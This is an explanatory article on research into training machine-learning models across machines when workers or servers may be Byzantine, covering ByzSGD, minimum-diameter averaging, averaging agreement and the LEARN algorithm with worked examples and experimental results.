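# El Mahdi El Mhamdi's work on collaborative learning without a trusted server

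## Training a model when no machine can be trusted

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines, each holding part of the data. The machines exchange model updates, usually through a central server, without moving the data. This is fairly easy if every machine works as intended. But machines crash, run buggy software, hold corrupted data and are sometimes hacked, and the more machines take part, the more likely it is that at least one has such a problem.

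Between 2019 and 2021, a group of researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and École Polytechnique near Paris studied how to train a model when no machine can be trusted, not even the central server. Most of their results are in two papers. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) keeps the server but spreads its work over several machines, some of which may be faulty. The group posted a first version in May 2019, merged it with a companion manuscript in June 2020 and presented the result that year at PODC, a conference on the theory of distributed computing. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) removes the server; it appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. "Heterogeneous" means that the participants'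 data may differ in kind, which the PODC paper does not allow. "Nonconvex" means that the error may have many separate low points, as it does for neural networks. The same five people wrote both papers, joined by Sadegh Farhadkhani for the second. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so El Mhamdi's first place does not indicate a larger share of the work.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi came to the subject through his doctorate at EPFL. His thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), first proves that the usual way of combining many machines' contributions is brittle, then develops three remedies, all of which still rely on an honest server. He had moved to École Polytechnique by the time of the Jungle paper. He is now a professor there and has projects on AI safety and on training algorithms for large language models, according to École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research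 in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026).

### One update step, and who computes it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize a measure of error called the loss. The gradient is a vector that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly computes the gradient g on a small random batch of data and moves the parameters θ a short way in the opposite direction.

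θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · gₜ

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the gradient is 4, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 4.6, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The method is called "stochastic" because a random batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the data.

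Computing gradients takes most of the computation in training a large model, and it is easy to divide among machines. In the parameter-server arrangement, one machine, the server, holds the parameters. At each step, the server sends the current parameters to the workers, and every worker computes a gradient on its share of the batch and sends it back. The server then averages the gradients and updates the parameters. Federated learning usually has the same layout but is used for a different reason. The participants, which may be phones or hospitals, keep their own data because the data are private or too hard to move, and they share only model updates. An operator who cannot see the data has little way to check whether an update came from honest computation on real records.

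### How one vector moves an average

In the example above, at θ = 5, suppose four of five workers are honest and send 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 as noisy estimates of the true gradient. The fifth, an attacker, sends −66. The average is then −10, and the update moves θ from 5 to 6, away from the best value of 3. The attacker can make the average equal any target U by sending 5U minus the sum of the other four numbers, which is −66 when U = −10. With vectors, the same calculation works in every coordinate.

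In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if a rule multiplies the workers' vectors by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up, a single bad worker can make it output any vector. The server could prevent this by giving that worker a weight of zero, but only if it knew which worker was bad. The median of the five numbers above is 4.0, so using the median instead would have withstood the attack. Much of the later research is a search for rules that behave like the median when the inputs are vectors with millions of entries.

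### The Byzantine adversary

In distributed computing, a Byzantine node is a participant that may behave arbitrarily, whether through malice, a bug or a hardware fault. The word comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. At most f of the n nodes are Byzantine, and an algorithm has to work without knowing in advance which ones. A worker that runs correct software on poisoned data also counts as Byzantine, because its gradients are wrong.

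El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that a single adversary controls all the Byzantine nodes and aims only to spoil the training. It sees the full training data, the algorithm, and every gradient and model sent over the network. Its nodes can coordinate, stay silent, or send different vectors to different neighbours. A real attacker is likely to know far less. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make this assumption because a guarantee against such an adversary also covers weaker attacks and accidental faults, such as a crashed disk.

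The proofs also depend on limits to what the adversary can do. It cannot alter messages between honest nodes. Receivers can verify who sent a message, so it cannot impersonate an honest node, and it cannot create extra identities (a Sybil attack). In practice this last limit may be the hardest to meet. The bound f is on the number of adversarial nodes, and an attacker who can open a thousand accounts will exceed almost any f. A consortium of hospitals can check its membership list. But in the Jungle paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues also give social network accounts as an example of nodes, and it is much harder for a social network to stop an attacker from opening many accounts.

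Both papers assume an asynchronous network, one with no upper limit on message delay. In the Jungle paper the adversary may even choose the delays, though it cannot hold honest messages back for ever. A node cannot tell a slow neighbour from a crashed one, so if it waited for all n messages it might wait for ever. It can safely wait for only n − f, its quorum. With ten nodes and f = 3, a node moves on after seven messages. Three of the seven may be Byzantine while three honest messages are still on their way, which leaves an honest majority of four to three. With nine nodes the same count gives a tie. This is roughly why the condition n > 3f appears throughout the subject.

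### Krum and the honest server

After their proof about averages, Blanchard and colleagues proposed a replacement for averaging called Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. For each gradient it receives, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other gradients. It then updates the model using only the gradient with the smallest total.

Krum counts only the distances to a gradient's near neighbours because two Byzantine workers could collude if the server summed the distances to all the gradients. One would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set away from the honest gradients, and the other would send that centre, which the server would select. With n workers, f of them Byzantine, Krum needs n > 2f + 2, so ten workers can include up to three Byzantine ones. It also needs the noise in the honest gradients to be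 small compared with the length of the true gradient. That gets harder as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a good solution. Larger batches reduce the noise and postpone the problem.

The work appeared at NeurIPS in 2017 as *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, and others soon proposed aggregation rules based on medians or redundant computation. Nearly all of these methods protect an honest server from bad workers, but they don't help if the server itself is Byzantine, since it can discard the gradients and write any model. A few methods, including BRIDGE and ByRDiE, had removed the server. According to the Jungle paper, though, these two required bounded delays, the same data distribution at every node and a strongly convex loss (one with a single bowl-shaped valley), which rules out neural networks.

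### Copying the server

In a footnote, Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable server and suggested that standard replication could remove this single point of failure. In state machine replication, the standard technique, several copies of the server start in the same state and apply the same updates in the same order, so any honest copy can stand in for the others. To settle the order, the copies must reach consensus, meaning that all honest nodes agree on exactly the same value.

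In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if a single node may crash, even if no node lies. They start from a state in which the nodes could still settle on either 0 or 1. They then show that for any message waiting for delivery, some ordering of events delivers it and leaves both outcomes possible. Chaining these orderings together delivers every message, but the nodes never decide.

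There are well-known ways around the theorem. A randomized protocol can finish with probability one, and consensus is also possible in a network whose delays eventually stay within a bound. Fischer and colleagues themselves wrote that their result does not make such problems unsolvable in practice. The case against consensus in machine learning therefore also rests on the amount of communication it requires. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue in the PODC paper that ordering every update would make the replicas frequently exchange gradients and parameter vectors, each up to several hundred megabytes, in systems where the network is already the bottleneck. This is an engineering judgement and weaker than a theorem. Replicas could, for instance, agree on a short fingerprint of each update and send the full data separately, although they would still need extra rounds of agreement at every step.

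They also point out that SGD does not need consensus. SGD is noisy and tolerates small errors, so two copies of the server need not hold identical parameters during training, as long as both end up with a good model. The algorithm in the PODC paper therefore lets the copies drift apart slightly and brings them back together from time to time.

### Approximate agreement and its price in high dimensions

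In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1985), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues had already developed a theory of approximate agreement, in which nodes finish with nearly equal numbers instead of identical ones. Every honest node must produce an output, any two honest outputs must lie within a chosen distance ε of each other, and every honest output must lie between the smallest and largest honest inputs.

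The basic method can be illustrated with four nodes, one of them Byzantine (f = 1), in a network where messages arrive on time. The honest nodes hold 0, 4 and 8. The Byzantine node sends 100 to the first, −100 to the second and 4 to the third. Each honest node drops the lowest and highest of its four values and averages the other two, which gives 6, 2 and 4. The spread of the honest values falls from 8 to 4, and they stay within their original range. Ten such rounds bring the spread below 0.01. In an asynchronous network the nodes cannot wait for every honest value, and the 1985 version needed n > 5f. In *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication*, Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer (2024) credit Abraham, Amit and Dolev with reaching the optimum, n > 3f, in 2004. No deterministic protocol can guarantee exact consensus under the same conditions.

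A model, however, is a vector, and for vectors "between the honest inputs" has to mean inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all (for three points, a triangle). Running the one-dimensional method on each coordinate separately can produce a vector outside the hull. In *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, Vaidya and Garg (2013) give the example of three honest nodes whose inputs are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and its two rearrangements, each a set of probabilities that sum to 1. Agreement coordinate by coordinate can produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the range of the honest inputs, but the entries sum to 1/2, so the vector is not a set of probabilities and lies outside the hull.

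Vaidya and Garg proved that approximate agreement on vectors with d entries, in an asynchronous network, is possible only if n > f(d + 2). To see why four nodes are too few when d = 2 and f = 1, put three nodes, A, B and C, at the corners of a triangle and let the fourth be silent. A cannot wait for the silent node, which may have crashed. But that node may just be slow, in which case B or C could be Byzantine. If B is Byzantine, a valid output for A must lie on the side of the triangle between A and C, and if C is Byzantine, it must lie on the side between A and B. A cannot tell which case it is in, so it must choose a point on both sides, and the only such point is its own corner. B and C must stay at their corners for the same reason, so the nodes never get closer. Five nodes are enough in two dimensions when f = 1, and each further dimension requires another f nodes.

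The bound is impractical for neural networks, since a model with a million parameters, small by current standards, would need 1,000,003 machines to tolerate a single faulty one. Computing time is another obstacle. The Jungle paper puts the local work of the known multidimensional method at nᵈ operations per round. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of approximate agreement by Ghinea and Liu-Zhang, still lists n > f(d + 2) as the exact threshold and describes the standard protocols as exponential in local computation. The alternatives it lists all either weaken the requirement that outputs stay in the convex hull or add assumptions about the inputs. In the Jungle paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues weakened the requirement. Their version, which they named averaging agreement, only requires the nodes to end up close to one another and near the honest average. This lowers the threshold from n > f(d + 2) to n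 > 3f.

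## Replacing the trusted server with several untrusted ones

The PODC paper's algorithm for training with several loosely synchronized servers is called ByzSGD. All honest servers start from the same random parameters. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for a quorum of models and takes their coordinate-wise median, which is the median of the first parameter across all the models, then of the second, and so on. It computes a gradient at the resulting model on its own batch of data.
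3. Each worker sends this gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for a quorum of gradients, combines them with a rule called minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and updates its own model.

Every T steps, the servers also send their models to one another, and each replaces its own with the coordinate-wise median of the first models it receives. Only these exchanges add a round of communication, since ordinary training also needs one message in each direction per step. However, with 20 workers and five servers, 100 models and 100 gradients cross the network at each step, compared with 20 of each with a single server.

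### Combining the gradients

MDA receives q gradients, up to f of them Byzantine. It computes the diameter of every subset of q − f gradients, which is the largest distance between any two members, and averages the subset with the smallest diameter. Suppose the gradients are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 10, and f = 1. The subset {0, 1, 2} has a diameter of 2, and every other subset of three has a diameter of at least 9, so MDA returns 1. The plain average of all four numbers is 3.25.

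A cleverer attacker would send 2.5 instead of 10. The tightest subset is then {1, 2, 2.5}, which leaves out the honest 0 and raises the output to about 1.83. The attacker still has some influence, but it is limited. If q is at least 2f + 1, any subset of q − f gradients contains at least one honest gradient. The diameter of the chosen subset also cannot exceed that of the honest gradients, because at least one subset of that size is entirely honest. The distance from the output to some honest gradient is therefore at most the diameter of the honest gradients.

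El-Mhamdi and colleagues preferred MDA to Krum partly because Krum uses only one of the gradients it receives, while MDA averages most of them, which cancels out some of their noise. However, MDA has to search through subsets of the gradients, and there can be too many. With 20 gradients and f = 8 there are 125,970, which a server can search, but with 100 gradients and f = 30 there are about 3 × 10²⁵. The PODC paper plays down this problem because the network is usually the bottleneck. That is reasonable for 20 workers, but with 100 one would need a rule that takes less computation. The paper allows any rule with a similar guarantee to replace MDA.

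### Pulling the servers together

Suppose four honest servers hold one-parameter models with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth server is Byzantine. Each honest server takes the median of four values, including its own, and at most one of the four is Byzantine. With an even number of values, the median is the mean of the middle two. The lowest median any honest server can get is 0.5, from 0, 1, 2 and a very low Byzantine value. The highest is 2.5. The gap between the lowest and highest honest values therefore falls from 3 to at most 2.

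With only four servers, each honest server could wait for at most three values, and a Byzantine value could then keep the median at the lowest or highest honest value. ByzSGD therefore needs 3f + 2 servers, one more than the usual minimum. For workers, 3f + 1 is enough. Here f is the number of Byzantine servers in the first condition and the number of Byzantine workers in the second.

Even with the extra server, an exchange sometimes leaves every honest server where it was. Suppose the honest servers are at 0, 0, 3 and 3. Each server at 0 receives 0 from the other server there, 3 from one of the servers at 3, and −100 from the Byzantine server, so its median is 0. Each server at 3 receives 3 from the other server there, 0 from one of the servers at 0, and 100 from the Byzantine server, so its median is 3. If the messages arrive in the same way next time, the honest servers will again stay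 where they are.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, at each exchange, every possible pattern of deliveries among the honest servers has at least a fixed probability ρ > 0. A helpful pattern therefore occurs eventually. For example, each of the four honest servers might hear from all four honest servers and no others, in which case they all compute the same median, 1.5.

### The theorem and its proof

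The main theorem states that the length of the true gradient, measured at any honest server's model, tends to zero as training goes on:

‖∇L(θₜ)‖ → 0 as t → ∞

Here L is the loss and ∇L(θₜ) is its true gradient at the server's parameters at step t. A zero gradient means the model has reached a flat point of the loss, which for a neural network may not be the lowest one. Reaching such a point is the usual standard of success for nonconvex problems.

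The first half of the proof shows that the honest servers' models converge to one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the spread, Δ, by taking the gap between the largest and smallest honest value of each parameter and adding up these gaps. They chose this measure because the ordinary distance between the two furthest servers does not always shrink at an exchange, whereas Δ can never grow there. Between exchanges the servers apply slightly different gradients and drift apart. The proof, which has the servers exchange models at every step, combines the two effects in one inequality for the average spread:

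E[Δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + 3dηₜl − ρ/4) · Δₜ + 6dηₜhσ′

In this formula, d is the number of parameters, ηₜ is the learning rate, h is the number of honest workers and σ′ is a bound on the noise in one worker's gradient. The constant l limits how fast the true gradient can change as the parameters change. The theorem requires the learning rate to fall towards zero. Once it is small enough, the bracket is less than 1 and the last term is negligible, so the spread shrinks towards zero.

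In the second half, the models are already nearly equal, so all the workers compute gradients at nearly the same point. Each server's update then resembles an ordinary SGD step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that this update points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss, then apply an existing convergence theorem for SGD to complete the proof.

### Where the assumptions bite

The second half of the proof works only while the true gradient is longer than 9hσ′ + Cdl²/ρ, where C is a constant, because otherwise the lower bound on average progress is not positive. The paper lists this condition as an assumption. Taken literally, the assumption contradicts the theorem, since a gradient that always stays above a positive threshold cannot tend to zero. The proof supports the weaker claim that the servers keep making progress until the gradient has shrunk to roughly the size of the threshold.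 The paper's discussion of its experiments agrees with this reading, as it describes MDA as converging only to a ball around a local minimum.

The floor may also be very high, because it contains 1/ρ. With five servers, one of them Byzantine, there are 256 possible delivery patterns among the honest servers, so ρ is at most 1/256. With eleven servers and f = 3, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ patterns. At that size, the formal guarantee is almost useless for predicting a real training run, though the servers may well converge much faster in practice than the proof shows.

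The assumption about delivery patterns also weakens the claim that ByzSGD works in a fully asynchronous network. The assumption is that every pattern has a minimum probability, which restricts message delays, although the PODC paper presents the algorithm as making no assumptions about them. The theorem covers unbounded delays only if they are random, because an adversary who controlled them could keep the servers at 0, 0, 3 and 3 forever by repeating the pattern that left them there.

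The appendix has a smaller gap. The proof that the median contracts the spread assumes a quorum of at most half the honest servers. Since the quorum must also be at least 2f + 2, this would require 5f + 4 servers, or nine for f = 1, whereas the paper's stated minimum is five. The gap looks easy to close. If each server waits for n − f models, one possible pattern is that every honest server receives models from exactly the honest servers, and their spread then drops to zero at once. The abstract of the 2022 journal version keeps the requirement of 3f + 2 servers and the claim about asynchronous networks, but changes "optimal" to "asymptotically optimal", since with one extra server the tolerated share only approaches one third as the number of servers grows.

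*Fantastyc* (2024), a design for federated learning that also tolerates Byzantine servers, avoids drift by going back to exact agreement. Its servers record the set of updates they collected in a blockchain, using separate fault-tolerant storage, so all the honest servers can aggregate the same set.

MDA also requires the noise in an honest worker's gradient, measured by its standard deviation, to be less than (n − f)/2f times the length of the true gradient. With 18 workers and f = 5, the limit is 1.3 times that length. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several gradients, has a much stricter limit of 0.08 times. In *Garfield*, a software library from the same laboratory, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) later gave a stricter condition for MDA, which lowers its limit in this example to about 0.92.

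El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked the condition on their own image-classification task. MDA met it at a typical batch size of 128 with one Byzantine worker, but with five it failed even at 256, the largest batch size they measured. Multi-Krum failed at 256 even with one Byzantine worker. They took these measurements over the first 100 steps of training, probably the easiest period, since the true gradient tends to shrink later. Later researchers reduced the noise by also using gradients from earlier steps. According to *Weight for Robustness* (2025), Karimireddy and colleagues first combined robust aggregation rules with momentum, a running average of past gradients, and such information from earlier steps proved crucial for the best performance against Byzantine workers.

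For federated learning, the most restrictive assumption is that every worker's data come from the same distribution. MDA drops values that are far from the others. In the example with 0, 1, 2 and 10, the 10 might come from an honest hospital whose patients have a rare disease, and MDA would still drop it. The PODC paper gives a hospital or bank with several branches as a motivating case, but real branches are unlikely to have identically distributed data.

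### A faster version for networks with bounded delays

If messages arrive within a known time, a server can wait for every honest worker, and 2f + 1 workers are enough. The number of servers stays at 3f + 2. Workers can also reduce the number of messages by fetching one model per step, from each server in turn, instead of a quorum of models. This variant comes from *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), in which the algorithm was called LiuBei.

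A worker that fetches a single model cannot take a median, so it applies two tests instead. The Lipschitz filter divides the change in the worker's gradient by the change in its model and rejects the new model if this ratio is high compared with past values. The outliers filter rejects a model that is too far from the worker's own prediction of the next one. The worker needs both because a Byzantine server could pass the Lipschitz filter with a distant model, or the outliers filter with a nearby model in a direction that increases the loss. If a model fails either test, the worker asks the next server. Every T steps, the worker again collects models from all the servers and takes their median.

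### Experiments

El-Mhamdi and colleagues built ByzSGD on TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and ran it on a research cluster, using up to 20 workers and six servers in the main experiments. By default, they trained CifarNet, a network of about 1.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The servers exchanged models every 333 steps, the longest interval their analysis allowed in this setup.

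They first measured how ByzSGD affects accuracy and speed when nobody attacks. Its final accuracy was about 5% lower than ordinary TensorFlow's, and the loss was larger with smaller batches. TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. The overhead in throughput, the number of updates per second, varied much more, from 24% to 176% for the synchronous variant and from 28% to 220% for the asynchronous one, so the 32% is a poor guide to how much longer a larger model would take to train. The synchronous variant was up to 70% faster than the asynchronous one, with the biggest gains on large neural networks, which take longest to send.

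In *Garfield*, Guerraoui and colleagues found that tolerating Byzantine servers as well as workers added 53% more overhead than tolerating Byzantine workers with a trusted server. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation for 11%. They also reported accuracy losses of up to 10%, which became obvious only in large deployments.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD against an attack called "a little is enough", in which Byzantine workers shift every coordinate of their gradients slightly, making them hard to distinguish from noisy honest ones. The damage became clear once more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With eight attackers among 20 workers, accuracy fell to about 40%, from 67% without an attack. Only the synchronous variant permits that many attackers, since the asynchronous one would need 25 workers to tolerate eight. El-Mhamdi and colleagues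 attribute the drop to gradient noise above MDA's limit, and larger batches did reduce the damage. The result therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows that a system can satisfy the limit on the number of attackers and still lose much of its accuracy.

The tests with bad servers went better, though they were easier. One Byzantine server either reversed the sign of its model, set a random 10% of the weights to zero, replaced the weights with random numbers, or multiplied each weight by 1.035. Training reached high accuracy in all four cases. But none of these attacks uses message delays to keep the honest servers apart, which is where the theory is most fragile. The tests of the filters also used only four servers, one fewer than the stated minimum for f = 1. When there was no attack, the filters rejected less than 1% of honest models. The sign-reversing server wasted up to 25% of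 the bandwidth, because workers had to fetch replacement models.

One question the paper leaves open is how to train without servers, when every machine is a worker and the workers' data differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought ByzSGD's methods might carry over directly, but they had no algorithm for this setting that was proven resilient and needed little communication.

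## Learning without any server as an agreement problem

The Jungle paper addresses that question. Every machine is now a node with its own data and its own copy of the model, and it exchanges messages directly with the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that training under these conditions is equivalent to averaging agreement, in which nodes must end up close to one another and near the honest nodes' average. They first posted the work in 2020 as *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem*.

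### What the nodes have to achieve

Let L⁽ʲ⁾ be the loss of honest node j on its own data, and L̄ the average of the honest nodes' losses. The nodes try to minimize L̄, although none of them can compute it. The difficulty depends on the heterogeneity K, the largest distance between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. If raising a parameter reduces the loss on one hospital's data but increases it on another's, K is large.

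An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for any tolerance δ > 0, the honest nodes' final models θ satisfy two conditions:

E[Δ(θ)²] ≤ δ²

E[‖∇L̄(θ̄)‖²] ≤ (1 + δ)² · C²K²

Here Δ is the diameter, θ̄ is the average of the honest models, and E is the average over the randomness in training. The first condition means the models end as close together as desired. The second means the gradient of the average loss at the average model has length at most about C·K. The models get near a flat point of L̄, but further training does not lower this bound.

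In C-averaging agreement, the honest nodes start with vectors x and finish with vectors y. For any whole number N, these must satisfy:

E[Δ(y)²] ≤ Δ(x)² / 4ᴺ

E[‖ȳ − x̄‖²] ≤ C² · Δ(x)²

So the diameter shrinks by a factor of at least 2ᴺ, while the average moves by at most C times the original diameter. If all the honest nodes start with the same vector, the diameter is zero, so they must keep that vector.

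Consensus requires identical outputs but does not ensure good ones, since the nodes might all agree on a Byzantine node's vector. Averaging agreement also drops the convex-hull requirement of approximate agreement. In the earlier example with three sets of probabilities, the point (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) lay outside the hull. Its distance from the honest average is 0.41 times the diameter, so averaging agreement allows it whenever C is at least 0.41.

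Averaging agreement can also be stricter than approximate agreement. Suppose eight honest nodes start at 0 and a ninth starts at 1. Approximate agreement allows every node to finish at 1, because 1 is within the range of the honest nodes' starting values. The average of those values is 0.11, so with C = 0.69, averaging agreement limits the final average to about 0.81.

### From agreement to learning

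The training algorithm, LEARN, can use any method of averaging agreement. All honest nodes start from the same random parameters, which they generate from a shared seed. At step t, each node does the following:

1. It computes a gradient on a batch of its own data.
2. It runs averaging agreement on the gradients with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, which shrinks their diameter by a factor of at least t.
3. It updates its model with the agreed gradient.
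4. It runs averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which at least halves their diameter.

After the last step, the nodes use the shared seed to pick one of the past steps at random, and each returns its model from that step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that returning the latest model may be more efficient in practice, though their proof does not cover it.

The agreement on models keeps small differences between the nodes' updates from accumulating. The gap between their gradients shrinks only like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so without this agreement the models could slowly drift apart. Agreement halves the models' diameter at every step, and the expected squared diameter then falls at least as fast as 1/t², up to a constant.

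The proof follows the average honest model and compares its movement at each step with the true gradient of L̄. There are four sources of error:

- The nodes compute their gradients at slightly different models.
- Each batch gives a noisy gradient.
- The agreement on models can shift their average.
- The agreement on gradients can shift theirs.

The first and third errors vanish as the models converge, and larger batches reduce the second. The fourth remains because Byzantine nodes can shift the average gradient by up to C times the diameter of the honest gradients, and the bound on that diameter tends to K. As long as the true gradient is clearly longer than C·K, a step still lowers the average loss, up to the errors that vanish.

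Reaching a tolerance δ takes on the order of 1/δ³ steps, with batches that grow to a size of about 1/δ² and then stay there. Halving δ therefore takes about eight times as many steps and batches four times as large, or roughly 32 times the computation. The nodes also need upper bounds on the noise, the initial loss and K in advance, because these bounds determine when to stop. Overestimates are safe but prolong training. Hospitals that cannot see one another's data may find it hard to bound K well, particularly because the bound must hold at every model that training passes through.

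If all the data come from the same distribution, K is zero. Honest gradients at the same model differ only through sampling noise, which larger batches can make as small as desired. The shift that Byzantine nodes can cause shrinks with this noise, so there is no C·K floor. For this case El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simpler algorithm, HOM-LEARN, in which each node updates its model with its own gradient and then runs agreement only on the models. With HOM-LEARN, the length of the loss gradient falls below any chosen δ.

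### From learning back to agreement

The converse uses a loss for which learning amounts to finding an average. Suppose the nodes have a learning algorithm and want to agree on vectors x⁽ʲ⁾. Each node gives the algorithm the loss

L⁽ʲ⁾(θ) = ½‖θ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖²

whose gradient is θ − x⁽ʲ⁾. The average gradient is θ − x̄, which is zero exactly at the average of the honest vectors. At any θ, two nodes' gradients differ by the difference between their starting vectors, so K equals the diameter Δ(x). A C-collaborative learning algorithm therefore returns nearly equal models whose average is within about C·Δ(x) of x̄. This is averaging agreement, with a constant that can be brought as close to C as desired.

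As a result, any lower limit on the constant in averaging agreement is also a limit on learning, whatever the training method. This limit is for the worst case, and an algorithm might do better on a particular neural network and dataset than on these very simple quadratic losses.

### Two agreement algorithms

In the first agreement algorithm, the nodes repeat MDA, the rule that averages the most tightly grouped vectors. In each round, every node sends out its current vector, waits for q vectors and replaces its own with their MDA average. Suppose q = n − f, so that two honest nodes each average n − 2f vectors, and let Δ be the honest diameter. The two averages may differ for two reasons:

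- Each may include up to f Byzantine vectors. Every vector that MDA keeps is within Δ of an honest vector common to both subsets, so a Byzantine vector in one subset is at most 2Δ from one in the other.
- Up to 2f of the honest vectors in one subset may be missing from the other. Honest vectors are at most Δ apart.

Adding these up, the distance between the two averages is at most

(2fΔ + 2fΔ) / (n − 2f) = 4f/(n − 2f) · Δ

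This is less than Δ exactly when n > 6f, so the algorithm needs at least 6f + 1 nodes. With ten nodes and f = 1, each round at least halves the diameter, whichever messages the adversary delays. LEARN therefore does not need ByzSGD's assumption that every delivery pattern has a minimum probability.

With only six nodes, the adversary can stop almost all progress. Suppose the five honest nodes are at −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. For each node at −1, the adversary delays the message from one of the nodes at 1 and sends −1.96. The node then has −1.96, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The tightest four are the first four, which average −0.99. The adversary does the same to the nodes at 1 with the signs reversed, so the diameter falls only from 2 to 1.98. It can make the progress as small as it likes by sending values closer to −2 and 2.

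For q = h, the bound that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove on MDA's averaging constant simplifies to

C = f(3h − 2f) / (h(h − 5f))

With n = 10, f = 1 and h = 9, C is 25/36, or about 0.69. The first round can shift the average by up to 0.35 times the original diameter, and each later round by up to half as much as the one before. With f = 1 and 100 honest nodes, C is only about 0.03.

MDA's search through subsets is again impractical with many nodes, because its running time grows exponentially with q if f is a fixed share of the nodes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which each node drops the f vectors furthest from its own and averages the rest. This takes time proportional to q, but it needs at least 7f + 1 nodes and works only if an honest node can trust its own data.

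The second agreement algorithm tolerates more Byzantine nodes. It uses reliable broadcast, which prevents a Byzantine node from giving different vectors to different neighbours. The nodes relay what they receive and accept a vector only when enough others report the same one. A further exchange ensures that any two honest nodes have at least n − f vectors in common. Each node then takes a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, dropping the f lowest and f highest values for every parameter and averaging the rest.

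All remaining values lie within the honest range for that parameter, and the sets kept by two honest nodes differ by at most f values. One round therefore shrinks the range to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size, a quarter of MDA's factor. This is less than 1 whenever n > 3f, so 3f + 1 nodes are enough. The first version of the paper also had a trimmed mean without reliable broadcast, which was faster but needed 4f + 1 nodes.

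The trimmed mean is less accurate than MDA in the worst case. In each coordinate, the average can move by up to 2f/h of the honest range, or 0.22 with ten nodes. Different nodes may be extreme in different coordinates, so the combined length of all the ranges can be up to 2√h times the largest distance between any two vectors. Multiplying the two factors gives C = 4f/√h, or 1.33 with ten nodes, almost twice MDA's value.

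These constants can be compared with what a node could achieve by training alone. At a flat point of its own loss, every other honest node's gradient has a length of at most K, so the average gradient has a length of at most K(h − 1)/h. With nine honest nodes, that is 0.89K. MDA's guarantee of 0.69K is better, but the trimmed mean's 1.33K is worse. For f = 1, MDA's guarantee beats training alone only with at least ten nodes, and the trimmed mean's only with at least 19. At seven nodes, the minimum for MDA, its constant is 2.67, so enough nodes for agreement may be too few to guarantee that collaboration improves the model. However, the actual error may be much smaller than these bounds, and nodes that train alone do not end up with a common model.

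If message delays are bounded, the thresholds fall to 4f + 1 nodes for MDA and 2f + 1 for the trimmed mean.

### What the experiments measured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues implemented both agreement algorithms in *Garfield*, with one variant of each for identically distributed data and another for data that differ between nodes. They compared these with decentralized training that used plain averaging. They set f = 1 and used batches of 100, although the proof for LEARN relies on growing batches.

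To test convergence, they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition model, on CIFAR-10 with seven nodes. All four variants followed roughly the same path as the baseline, and those for identically distributed data did better than the other two. They measured throughput with ten nodes and models of up to 23 million parameters. The MDA variants ran faster than the reliable-broadcast variants, which send many more messages. The variants for identically distributed data slowed training much less than the other two because they need fewer communication rounds. Small models slowed down the most in relative terms, because the baseline left much of the network's capacity unused when training them.

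El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not report any attacks in these runs or describe giving the nodes different kinds of data. The experiments therefore show how much the protection reduces performance when every node behaves well, but do not test whether it works.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) later tested MDA under attack in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which reversed the sign of its gradients. The other clients' data differed only slightly. MDA reached over 91% accuracy with a trusted server, but training failed to converge without one, and after 100 rounds some clients had good models and others did not.

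This result is worrying for MDA but does not refute the theorem about LEARN. In the decentralized system that Cambus and colleagues describe, the clients agree on gradients and then update their own models, but they do not then agree on the models. The system therefore has no step to correct drift between the models, which may explain why only some of them learned well.

### Later agreement rules

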